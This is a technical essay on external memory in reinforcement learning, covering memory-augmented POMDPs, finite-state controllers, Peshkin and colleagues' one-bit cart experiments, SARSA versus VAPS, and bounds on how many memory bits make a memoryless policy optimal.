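# External Memory and Writable Agent State as Part of the Environment

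## Where does an agent end, and why place its memory outside?

A shopping list is a memory kept outside the head. Writing one changes what the shopper will see later, so in the shop they need only act on what is in view. A string round a finger or a book left by the front door works the same way. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling use these habits as the model for a machine that carries no record of the past but can change what it will perceive next.

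Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to act. In this field, an external memory is storage that the designer treats as part of the program's environment. The program changes the memory by acting and reads it as part of what it observes. Researchers tried the idea in the 1990s with memories of a single bit, and language-model agents now keep notes and files in much the same way. These designs all depend on someone deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins.

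### Acting on what is in view

In the standard model, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and one step later the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, for choosing actions, and learning means improving the policy to increase total reward over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one for each step of delay.

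In the simplest case, the agent observes the whole state of the environment, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this Markov property as a requirement that the state include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. When it does, a memoryless policy, which looks only at the current observation, can do as well as any other policy.

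In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the true state, only observations that depend on it. Two states may therefore produce the same observation but call for different actions. Unlike a memoryless policy, a history-based policy can sometimes tell them apart because it can use all past observations and actions.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman give a small example in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. A corridor has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and position 2 is the goal. A machine can move left or right, a move into an end wall leaves it where it was, and its only sensor reports whether it is at the goal. Any move made at the goal earns a reward of 1 and puts the machine at random in position 0, 1 or 3. A memoryless policy has to treat those three positions alike. If it always goes right, the machine eventually gets stuck at position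 3, and if it always goes left, it gets stuck at position 0. The best memoryless policy chooses at random, going right about 72% of the time, and earns a reward about every 3.9 moves on average, compared with every three for a policy that can count its moves.

The classical way to use the history is to compress it into a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Write b(s) for the probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) for the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and O(a, s′, o) for the chance of then observing o. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

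b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) · [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over the states the machine may have come from, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to one. Just after a reward in the corridor, the belief over positions 0 to 3 is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). If the machine then moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have started at 1, because that move would have reached the goal. A start at 0 puts it at 1, and a start at 3 leaves it at 3, so the belief becomes (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). A second move right without seeing the goal gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so one step left reaches the goal.

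A policy that picks the best action for every belief is optimal for the POMDP, but updating the belief requires complete knowledge of T and O, and the beliefs form a continuum. Even for a fixed number of steps, finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The corridor problem requires much less. Its optimal policy is to follow the pattern right, right, left, breaking off whenever the goal appears, so the machine only has to keep track of its place in the pattern. Cassandra and colleagues draw this policy as a graph of three nodes, each labelled with an action, with an arrow to follow for each observation. Such a graph is called a finite-state controller.

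### The same dial on either side of the line

Suppose the machine keeps its place with a three-way dial. Setting 1 records a first move right, setting 2 a second move right and setting 3 a move left. Four rules run the machine:

- Dial at 1, no goal: turn the dial to 2 and go right.
- Dial at 2, no goal: turn the dial to 3 and go left.
- Dial at 3, no goal: turn the dial to 1 and go right.
- Goal: turn the dial to 3 and go left, whatever it read before.

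One description treats the dial as part of the agent. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) represents an agent in general by an agent state, a function that computes the next agent state from the current one and the latest action and observation, and a policy that maps agent states to actions. In this paper, agent state covers everything about the agent, including its learned weights. In the corridor, the agent state is the dial setting, and turning the dial updates it.

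The other description treats the dial as part of the environment. The agent now observes the goal sensor and the dial, and it acts by moving and by setting the dial. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) call the combination of the original environment and the memory a memory-augmented environment. The four rules stay the same, but they are now a memoryless policy.

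| | Dial inside the agent | Dial in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2 (goal or no goal) | 6 (the same, with the dial reading) |
| Actions | 2 (left or right) | 6 (the same, with a new dial setting) |
| Environment states | 4 | 12 |
| Status of the four rules | State update plus policy | Memoryless policy |

The machine makes the same moves under both descriptions and collects a reward every three moves on average.

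Meuleau, Kim and colleagues prove the general version in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013). When the current node of any finite controller is paired with the current state of the world, the sequence of pairs is a Markov chain. The pairs also define a new decision problem in which the agent sees the node but not the world's state. Finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is the same as finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in that problem. The size of the action set depends on when the agent writes to memory. In their construction, the agent chooses a next node for each possible observation before the observation arrives, which for the corridor would mean 2 × 3² = 18 actions instead of six.

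Neural networks can be described in the same two ways. A recurrent network takes in an observation and a hidden state, and outputs an action and the next hidden state. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) leave both computations unchanged but treat the hidden state as part of the system being controlled. This let them train the network without backpropagation through time, the usual method, which traces errors back through every earlier step and often goes wrong over long sequences.

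### Is there a right place for the line?

Sutton and Barto's rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore fall outside the agent, and so does the computation of reward, even when it happens inside the robot's body and the agent knows exactly how it works. They write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the boundary "represents the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

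Taken literally, the rule is awkward for external memory. The agent can turn the dial to any setting, so the dial should count as part of the agent. One answer is that an agent may control what it writes without controlling what it later reads, since paper gets wet and other people edit files. Designers may also restrict what the agent can write. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition, the memory's next content can depend on chance and on what has just happened in the environment, as well as on the agent's choice. Neither answer applies to a private and perfectly reliable dial, so the only reason left for placing it outside the agent is convenience.

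Sutton and Barto accept reasons of that kind. They allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes, and they set an exercise on driving in which the actions could be moving the wheel and pedals, applying torque at the tyres, twitching muscles or choosing a destination. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on choices such as where to draw this boundary. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who can treat it as part of the body that acts and senses or as a separate object. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

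*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes an agent and its environment mathematically as a frame, which consists of a set of options for each and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. Many frames can describe the same world. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. According to *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), a memory need not lie wholly in the agent or wholly in the environment. The paper's experiments concern surroundings that nobody designed as storage.

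### What the line does to values and guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that a good deal of theory changes with where the boundary is drawn, even if the machine behaves identically. For example, programs that learn to play Atari video games commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking can count as the last thing the environment does or the first thing the agent does, and the program runs the same way in both cases. Yet much of the theory rests on the optimal value function, Q*, which gives the total reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally from then on. Because Q* is a function of states, moving the boundary changes the states and therefore changes Q*.

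Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often, and a single available action, which pays 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can represent only one estimate, 0.5 for both. If A and B count as separate states, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate has a mean squared error of 0.25. If the inability to tell A from B counts as part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward worth 0.5 on average, and the estimate is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees the program at least

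v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the optimal expected reward, ε_approx is the error of the best available estimate, ε is the error due to limited data or imperfect fitting, and C reflects how thoroughly the data cover the actions. With ε = 0 and C = 1, the theorem promises 0.5 under the second description and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 under the first. The second figure is an empty promise, because no reward in the problem is below zero. The program earns 0.5 on average either way.

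Where the line between agent and environment is drawn affects the value functions, the optimal policy, the value of that policy, and the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate of value and the estimate implied by the next reward and state. It doesn't affect the expected return of one fixed policy from the usual starting conditions, because anyone can measure that by running the policy many times and averaging, without saying where the agent ends. In the corridor, the four rules earn one reward per three moves whether the dial is inside or outside the agent, but the "best memoryless policy" is the weighted coin when the dial is inside and the four rules when it is outside. Moving the dial across the line differs from Jiang's shrinking step because it gives the agent new actions as well as new observations.

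Jiang also considers an extreme placement of the boundary, called "boundary 0". Chance events in a simulated game come from a pseudorandom number generator. If the generator's internal state counts as part of the game's state, the game becomes deterministic, and its optimal policy is that of a player who knows every future roll of the dice. Imitating such a player can be worthless. Suppose a task ends in a reward of 1 with probability p, and good early play raises p. The ending can be recast as one of two hidden states, each with a different winning action. A demonstrator who can see the state always wins and has no reason to play the early part well, so a learner who cannot see it copies early moves that may be arbitrary.

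Jiang still does not reject analyses that depend on the boundary, which are mathematically easier. The constructive part of the paper proves guarantees for one representative algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration, from assumptions whose truth does not depend on where the boundary is drawn.

### Why put memory outside?

The main attraction of external memory is that the learner can stay simple. It only has to map what it currently observes to an action, without processing histories, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then search for a policy. They add that the best memoryless policy with access to external memory is at least as good as the best one without it, since the agent can always ignore the memory. However, the learner still has to find that policy, and the memory gives it more actions to choose from.

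An engineer can also inspect explicit memory, such as a dial or a file, at any moment, which is harder with the hidden state of a recurrent network. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) pursues a similar advantage by converting strategies from tables that map observation sequences to actions into compact finite-state controllers. To understand a memory, though, the engineer also needs to know the rules that use it, because setting 2 on the dial means "second move right" only under those rules.

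Placing memory outside the agent raises three questions. The first is whether ordinary algorithms can learn what is worth recording, since writing to memory brings no immediate reward and may help only many steps later. The second is how much memory is enough. Peshkin and colleagues distinguish an "internal agent", which learns, from the "entire agent", which includes the memory bits, and they state that with enough bits, an optimal memoryless policy for the internal agent makes the entire agent behave optimally. The third is whether the usual convergence proofs still hold when the world's state remains hidden.

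The last question is when an agent would have a reason to write something false in its memory. Cassandra and colleagues consider a related worry about agents that plan with belief states, which might seem to earn reward merely for believing that they are in a good state. They dismiss it because Bayes' rule fixes how beliefs update, so the agent cannot choose to delude itself. An agent with a writable memory, however, chooses what goes into it.

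## How do memory-setting actions work?

In 1999 Peshkin and colleagues gave a learning program one or more memory bits and actions that change them. The program learned how to use the bits from rewards alone, with the same learning rule for writing as for moving.

Researchers working on classifier systems, programs that learn sets of condition-action rules, had pursued the idea by 1989. In 1993 Michael Littman discussed a hypothetical agent that learns to control a binary memory. Littman's early work used branch and bound to search for policies, a method that rules out whole groups of candidates at once but needs a complete model of the problem. The method in Mario Martín's 1998 doctoral thesis needed no such model and found good policies for complicated simulated tasks, including visual search and stacking blocks. However, Martín assumed that some deterministic policy would reach the goal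 from every starting point within a specified number of steps, and did not try to find short routes. Peshkin and colleagues wanted a method with fewer restrictions and a firmer theoretical basis.

### A cart with one bit

The main example is a cart on a track with five locations. The cart starts empty at the left end, called Unload. To earn a reward, it has to drive to the right end, called Load, where it picks up cargo, and then return to Unload. The three locations in between look identical, and the cart cannot sense whether it is carrying anything.

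Without memory, the cart has the same problem as the machine in the corridor, and its best option is again to choose at random. If it tosses a fair coin at each middle location, the round trip takes 32 moves on average. If its choices could depend on whether it was loaded, the trip would take eight.

One bit is enough to fix this. Suppose the bit starts at 1 and the cart can either move or change the bit on each step, but not both.

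| Step | Cart sees | Bit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unload | 1 | Go right |
| 2–4 | Middle of track | 1 | Go right |
| 5 | Load | 1 | Clear the bit |
| 6 | Load | 0 | Go left |
| 7–9 | Middle of track | 0 | Go left |

On step 9 the cart reaches Unload and collects the reward. In the middle of the track, it moves right on the way out and left on the way back, even though the policy is memoryless. If the bit started at 0, the program could learn the opposite convention and still need only one write. A cart making repeated trips would need another write at Unload to set the bit again.

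### The price of a write

The table uses separate actions for moving and writing. If there are L bits and each has an action that flips it, the program gains L extra actions. Peshkin and colleagues used a single bit in their experiments, with one action to set it and another to clear it. Alternatively, each action can combine a move with a complete new setting of the memory, which gives 2^L actions for each move. For a cart with two moves and ten bits, separate writing gives 12 actions and combined writing gives 2,048. Either way, the program has to learn what to do for every combination of observation and memory setting, and three observations and ten bits give 3,072 combinations.

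Peshkin and colleagues usually preferred separate writing because it keeps the action set small. But each write takes a time step, and changing several bits takes several. The cart needs nine steps instead of eight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.48 at the start if it comes on the eighth step, and about 0.43 if it comes on the ninth. They fix this by leaving memory-setting actions out of the discounting, which brings the value back to 0.48. This works as long as the world doesn't change during the write. If the cart were also balancing a pole, the pole would keep falling during the write, and changing the discounting would not prevent that.

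Choosing a move and a memory change together can also make learning harder. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999) describes Pier Luca Lanzi's classifier system with memory bits, which learned moves and memory changes as tightly coupled pairs. The system did not always converge well when places that looked the same required different actions. Lanzi's next version loosened the coupling during exploration.

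### A general definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues put designs like these into one formal scheme in 2020. For a given POMDP, they define an external memory by four things:

- M, a finite set of memory states.
- W, a finite set of write actions.
- Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′), the writing distribution. It gives the probability that the memory changes from m to m′ when the agent chooses write w. The probability may also depend on the observation o, the ordinary action a, the reward r and the next observation o′.
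- η, the distribution from which the memory's initial state comes.

The agent chooses a and w together at each step, so this is the combined design, and writing costs no time.

For a single reliable bit, M and W are both {0, 1}, and Γ always sets m′ equal to w. For a notebook that sometimes smudges, Γ occasionally sets m′ independently of w. The definition also covers a buffer that always stores the last k observations. W then has only one element, so the agent cannot choose what the memory stores.

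Toro Icarte and colleagues also show that a memory-augmented environment is itself a POMDP. Its hidden state is the triple (s, m, o), the agent observes the pair (m, o), and the probability of moving to (s′, m′, o′) with reward r is

p(s′, r | s, a) · ω(o′ | s′) · Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

where p describes how the world changes and ω how observations depend on its state. The triple has to include o because the agent may write the current observation into memory, so the next memory state can depend on it. The result means that existing theorems about memoryless policies in POMDPs apply to agents with external memory too. It also means that adding a memory does not by itself turn the problem into an MDP, and this affects which learning rules work.

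### Learning from the end of the trial

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning rules. Both keep a table with a number Q(x, a) for each observation x and action a, where x includes the bit and a may be a write. In SARSA, Q(x, a) estimates the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a on seeing x. After each step the program calculates

δ = r + γQ(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)

and adds αδ to Q(x, a). Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, x′ and a′ are the next observation and action, and α sets the speed of learning. The better-known Q-learning rule uses the highest Q available at x′ instead, whether or not the program goes on to take that action. Peshkin and colleagues consider SARSA the better choice when part of the state is hidden. What a given observation stands for depends on how the program behaves, so its value makes sense only for the policy in use.

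This rule can still reinforce the wrong action when there is a writable bit. Suppose the cart is halfway out, empty, and clears the bit too early. Its observation is now "middle of track, bit 0", which under a good policy normally means that it is loaded and close to its reward. The Q-value for that observation is high, so δ is positive, and the program raises its estimate for clearing the bit early, even though the cart will drive back to Unload with nothing to deliver.

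SARSA(λ), which Loch and Singh describe in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, reduces the problem by letting later events correct earlier estimates. Each pair of observation and action has a trace, which the program sets to 1 when it visits the pair and multiplies by γλ on every other step. The program then adds αδ times each pair's trace to that pair's entry in the table. When λ is 0, only the latest pair's estimate changes. When λ is 1, the updates over a whole trial move each pair's estimate towards the reward that actually followed it, so the empty cart's wasted trip counts against the early write.

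Loch and Singh had good results in 1998 with λ = 0.9, and values between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best on all four of their test problems. In one maze, their program found a policy that needed 416 steps in total from all 46 starting points. Littman's branch-and-bound search had found that no memoryless policy does better, and a program that could see its exact position would need 404. Loch and Singh were a little surprised that λ = 1 was not the best setting, since other researchers had recommended it for problems with hidden state. Peshkin and colleagues, however, found that λ = 1 was best for the five-location cart. Loch and Singh's programs never wrote to a memory, so they could not make the early-write mistake. Loch and Singh suggested that each problem has a minimum λ, large enough to connect an action to the first unambiguous evidence about it. For the cart, that evidence arrives only at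 the end of the trip.

The other learning rule is VAPS, short for "value and policy search", which comes from Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*. The program chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q(x, a)/c), where a lower temperature c makes it favour the highest Q more strongly. It adjusts the Q-values to reduce the expected total, over a trial, of the error

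e = (1 − β) · e_SARSA + β · e_policy

The first part, e_SARSA, is half the mean squared value of δ, so it measures how inconsistent successive estimates are. The second part, e_policy, is a constant minus the discounted reward at that step. With β = 0, the program is trained only to make its estimates consistent. With β = 1, it is trained only to earn more reward, and the Q-values become preferences between actions instead of predictions. VAPS then reduces to REINFORCE, an earlier method by Ronald Williams. Baird and Moore showed that VAPS converges even when part of the state is hidden, provided that the Q-values stay bounded and the learning rate shrinks towards zero. The resulting policy may be only locally optimal.

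In Baird and Moore's own test problem, a mixture of the two errors learned much faster than either alone, but Peshkin and colleagues found that the cart needed β at or very near 1. One reason is that no table of this kind can give consistent estimates for a cart that drives correctly. On the way out, the cart moves from "middle of track, bit 1" to another location that looks exactly the same, and it receives no reward for the move. For δ to be zero there, Q would have to equal γQ, which is possible only if Q is zero. But a reward lies ahead, so the true value is positive. A program that tries to make the estimates consistent is therefore working towards the wrong goal. A smaller β is also impractical because an unbiased update would require two independent samples of what follows the same action, and a cart that has already moved can supply only one.

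### Which action takes the blame

Peshkin and colleagues tested SARSA(1) and VAPS(1), which are the two rules with λ and β set to 1, on five small problems:

- a problem from Baird and Moore's paper, which needs no memory;
- an 11-state maze with six different observations;
- a three-location version of the cart problem;
- the five-location cart;
- the five-location cart with a second loading place.

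For every problem except Baird and Moore's, the program had one memory bit. Its Q-values started small and random, and a trial that took four times as many steps as the best solution ended with a penalty of −1. Both rules easily learned optimal policies for the first three problems.

Peshkin and colleagues averaged the results for the two versions of the five-location cart over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. With one loading place, the rules did about equally well. Most runs reached the optimal nine steps and stayed there, but a few reached it and then got worse.

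The second loading place was a trap. If the cart picked up its load there, it received a punishment at the end instead of a reward. VAPS(1) consistently learned a nearly optimal policy, but SARSA(1) did not. The difference comes from how they spread the blame when a cart that usually drives well makes a random mistake. SARSA(1) lowers its estimate for every choice made during the trial, including all the correct ones. In VAPS(1), when the only reward R comes at the end of the trial, at step T, the change to each entry in the table is

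ΔQ(x, a) = (α/c) · γ^T · R · [N(x, a) − N(x) · Pr(a | x)]

where N(x) is how often the program saw x during the trial and N(x, a) is how often it responded with a. The bracket is therefore the number of times it took the action minus the number of times it would have been expected to. Suppose the program saw x once and took an action that it chooses 95% of the time. The bracket is 0.05. If it took an action that it chooses only 5% of the time, the bracket is 0.95, so the unusual action gets 19 times as much of the blame. The same applies to writes, because a write is just another action in the table.

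Peshkin and colleagues designed the trap to find a case where VAPS might do better. The result shows that the choice of learning rule can determine whether a program learns to use its memory, but not how often this happens. All the problems were tiny, and later attempts with more bits went badly.

### A write is a change of node

The cart's policy can also be drawn as a finite-state controller. The graph has one node for each combination of observation and bit, six in all, and each node is labeled with the cart's action for that combination. After the action, the new observation and the value of the bit determine the next node. With L bits and |O| possible observations, the graph has 2^L · |O| nodes (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 1999, *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*). A controller without this fixed layout can be much smaller. In their companion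 paper, Meuleau and colleagues note that two nodes are enough for the cart. In the first, the cart goes right until it sees Load, and in the second, it goes left until it sees Unload. Moving from the first node to the second serves the same purpose as clearing the bit.

The conversion also works in the other direction, as with the dial in the corridor. The external memory only has to store the number of the current node, so a controller with N nodes needs log₂ N bits, rounded up.

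With VAPS, at least, a program with external memory bits also makes exactly the same learning updates whether the designer counts a write as an action on the environment or as a step inside the agent. This is because Meuleau and colleagues extended VAPS to controllers by keeping one running total for action choices and another for node changes, and both totals enter the update in the same way.

They tried the extended rule on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, but hid the speeds of the cart and pole. Memoryless policies failed. Controllers with more nodes did better, up to ten, the largest number tried, though it was unclear how much they would have improved beyond 500,000 trials. When the speeds were visible and memory was unnecessary, a two-node controller learned more slowly than a memoryless policy because it had more possibilities to search.

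If a full model of the problem is available, a program can calculate a controller instead of learning one by trial and error. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, starts with any controller and works out the value of being at node i when the world is in state s:

vᵢ(s) = r(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, aᵢ) · Pr(z | s′, aᵢ) · vⱼ(s′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and observations z, aᵢ is the action at node i, and j is the node that follows i when the observation is z. The algorithm then generates candidate nodes. A candidate replaces an existing node if it is at least as good in every state, and otherwise joins the controller as a new node. The algorithm then removes nodes that are no longer needed. On one standard test problem, about a shuttle between two space stations, the algorithm took 340 seconds to get within 0.01 of the optimum, compared with 14,258 seconds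 for the usual method of improving value estimates alone. But each round becomes too slow with more than about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations. Some POMDPs also have no optimal finite controller, and for those the algorithm may keep improving its approximation without ever reaching the optimum.

Fixing the amount of memory in advance, as Peshkin and colleagues did, stops the controller from growing. But Meuleau and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their branch-and-bound search still solved mazes with almost 1,000 states in under six hours, using four-node controllers. Lusena and colleagues found that their search programs were more likely to find a policy as good as the best when given more memory states than the best policy needs, although each search took longer.

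Learning without a model is also difficult at the very start. In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2002), Aberdeen and Baxter extended the REINFORCE approach of Peshkin and colleagues to tasks with no natural end. Their method adjusts the controller's probabilities along the gradient, the direction that most increases the average reward. They proved that the gradient for the memory is zero if the program's actions do not depend on the memory and the next memory state does not depend on the current one. A small change in what the program writes then makes no difference to its reward, because the program does not yet use what it reads. A controller that starts with nearly equal probabilities for everything is close to this situation. The five-location cart started that way and still learned, but Aberdeen and Baxter report that controllers failed to learn to use their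 memory on harder problems.

Aberdeen and Baxter's remedy was to allow only a few randomly chosen transitions out of each memory state, so that different histories lead to different memory states from the beginning. They tested it on the Heaven/Hell problem, in which the agent has to visit a signpost, remember which way it points, and later turn left or right. The reward can come up to 11 steps after the choices that matter. They used 20 memory states, although three are enough in theory. With three transitions out of each state, eight of ten runs reached a target of a little over half the best possible reward rate, and at least one found the best policy. With all transitions allowed, none of the ten runs reached the target. These fully connected controllers failed even when Aberdeen and Baxter calculated the gradient from a complete model of the problem. That gradient was zero to within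 the computer's precision, so more experience would not have helped.

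## When does external memory make a memoryless policy optimal?

A policy that sees only the current observation and the contents of a memory can do as well as one that sees the whole past, if the memory can distinguish between pasts whose differences matter for choosing actions. In that case such a policy exists, but computing it may be impractical even with a perfect model of the problem, and a program that learns by trial and error may settle on a worse one.

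### What a policy loses without memory

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give a small example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). A machine has two actions, A and B, and two states that look identical. In state 1, action B earns a reward of R and takes the machine to state 2. In state 2, action A earns R and takes it back to state 1. The wrong action in either state earns a reward of −R and leaves the machine where it is.

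Suppose R is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the machine is equally likely to start in either state. The expected totals are then as follows.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 9 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 |
| Always A, or always B | −9 |

Alternating works because A always leaves the machine in state 1 and B always leaves it in state 2. The first action is a guess, and every later one is right. A policy that always chooses A leaves the machine in state 1 after one step and receives a penalty on every step after that. The gaps in the table grow in proportion to R, so a deterministic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than a random one, and a random one can be arbitrarily worse than a policy that uses the past. One bit that records the last action raises the total from 0 to 9. No memory can raise it to 10, because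 nothing reveals the starting state before the first action.

Kaelbling (1996) describes a worst case, in which an agent is looking for a printer and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. But when Cohen and Parmentier (2022) tested memoryless policies on a public library of POMDPs in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-based one on 60% of the problems. Their policies could follow a different rule at each time step, though, so they did use a clock.

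### Memory that keeps beliefs apart

The belief state contains everything in the history that helps an agent choose well, so an agent that can work out its belief from its memory and current observation needs nothing else. Toro Icarte and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let f be a rule that picks a write for each combination of memory state, observation and action. If the agent follows f through a history H, the memory ends up in one of a set of states, Ω_f(H). The set has a single member if the memory is reliable, and may have more if chance affects what it stores. The memory is "sufficiently expressive" if there is some f such that, for any two histories H₁ and H₂ that end in the same observation,

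if b(H₁) ≠ b(H₂), then Ω_f(H₁) and Ω_f(H₂) have no memory state in common.

Here b(H) is the belief after history H. When the condition holds, the best memoryless policy for the memory-augmented environment does as well as the best history-based policy for the original problem.

If f meets the condition, every pair of memory state m and observation o that can arise under f determines exactly one belief. The best history-based policy needs only the belief, so a memoryless policy can imitate it. On reading (m, o), the memoryless policy looks up the belief, takes the action a that the history-based policy would take, and writes f(m, o, a). If the memory has followed f so far, the belief is correct, so the action is correct too, and the write keeps the memory consistent with f. The two policies therefore always act alike. No other memoryless policy can do better, because a history-based policy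 could reconstruct the memory's contents from the history.

The last step needs some care because, in Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition, the memory may also record rewards, which could carry information that the observations do not. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that research on learning in POMDPs implicitly counts rewards among the observations, in which case recording rewards adds no further information.

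### How many bits?

For a memory made of k bits, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the condition holds if

k ≥ ⌈log₂ |O|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, |O| is the number of observations and |A| the number of ordinary actions. To find u, take each observation in turn, count the different beliefs that an agent could hold on seeing it, and keep the largest count.

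The three terms correspond to the agent's last observation, its last action and its belief at that time, all of which it stores. It cannot store its new belief directly, because it writes to memory before it sees the next observation. Once that observation arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the observation and the three stored items.

In Peshkin and colleagues' five-location cart problem, the observations are Unload, Load and "middle of track", which covers locations 2, 3 and 4, so |O| is 3 and the first term is 2. The cart can move left or right, so the second term is 1. Since the cart always starts empty at Unload and its moves never fail, its history determines exactly where it is and whether it is loaded. In the middle, three locations, each with the cart loaded or empty, give six possible beliefs. At either end, only one belief is possible while the trial lasts. So u is 6,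 the third term is 3, and the formula gives six bits, although one bit is enough to control the cart optimally.

Part of the excess comes from storing the information used to compute a belief instead of the belief itself. The cart can predict the result of each move, so it could write its next belief directly, and three bits would then cover the six possibilities. The other two bits still distinguish beliefs that call for the same action. In the middle of the track, the cart needs to know whether it is loaded but not exactly where it is. The condition is therefore sufficient for an optimal memoryless policy but not necessary.

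The bound differs between versions of the problem, but the cart needs the same thing in each. Meuleau and colleagues used a track with eight locations, and *Learning from Scarce Experience* uses a cart that can see its position but not its load.

| Version of the cart problem | Observations | u | Bits by the formula | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five locations | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Eight locations | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
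| Five locations, position visible | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

A random start can raise u further, because beliefs about the cart's position may then be spread over several locations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) reprints a version with a random start, written by Doug Aberdeen in 2001, with a comment that one bit of memory is still enough.

If an engineer followed the formula, the extra bits would slow learning. With each action combining a move and a write, going from one bit to six would enlarge the cart's table from 24 entries to 24,576.

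### When there are infinitely many beliefs

The formula gives no finite answer if u is infinite, and a noisy sensor is enough to make u infinite. Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors, and its sensor points to the correct one 80% of the time. Each reading multiplies the odds by four in favour of the door it points to. If the left door is ahead by n readings, its odds are 4ⁿ to 1, so every n gives a different belief.

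A finite memory may still be enough. If the best policy is to open a door as soon as the readings favor it by three, the machine only has to count from −2 to 2. But Hansen showed that some problems have no optimal finite controller, and for these a finite memory allows at most a near-optimal policy.

With discounting, there is always a finite-memory policy within any chosen distance ε of the best, as long as rewards are bounded and there are finitely many observations and actions. The agent can record everything for the first N steps and act arbitrarily afterwards, because if N is large enough, later rewards are discounted too heavily to matter. This argument fails if the goal is the average reward over an endless run, because the rewards from the first N steps don't affect that average. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) proves that every POMDP still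 has a finite-memory policy within ε of the best in this case. The theorem gives no bound on how many memory states the policy needs. A record of a fixed number of recent steps is not always enough, since a finite memory can retain an event from any time in the past.

### Why the result is not an MDP

In a memory-augmented environment, the agent sees the memory state m and the observation o but not the state of the world. This is an MDP for the agent only if m and o determine the probabilities of what comes next. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a "recall task" to show that they may not, even when the memory is large enough for an optimal policy. Every state looks the same, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it takes actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ in that order. Its memory holds one past action, along with the observation. The best policy saves each action, so when the memory contains a₂, it takes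 a₃ and collects the reward. But an agent that mistakenly started with a₂ and saved it would have the same memory and observation, and taking a₃ would earn it nothing.

Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions that rule this out. They call whatever the agent bases its choice on an agent state, z, which here is the pair (m, o). It is an information state if, for every history H and action a,

- the expected reward given H and a depends only on z and a;
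- the probabilities of the next agent state given H and a also depend only on z and a.

The second condition holds automatically if z and a predict the next observation as well as the full history does. Sinha and Mahajan's theorem is that when both conditions hold, an agent can treat z as the state of an ordinary MDP. It solves

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) · max Q(z′, a′)

where the sum runs over next agent states z′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Choosing the action with the highest Q then gives a policy as good as any history-based one. The belief state always meets both conditions.

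The one-bit cart fails both, even though its policy is optimal. When the reading is "middle of track, bit 0", moving left earns the reward if the loaded cart is next to Unload and nothing if it is further away. The history distinguishes these two cases but the reading does not, which is also why no table of Q-values could be consistent for that cart. The three-bit memory passes both, as long as the agent keeps recording its true situation.

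If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. Let ε be the error in predicting rewards and δ the error in predicting the next agent state, with later errors discounted. The policy then falls short of the best by at most

2/(1 − γ) · [ε + γ · δ · ρ(V)]

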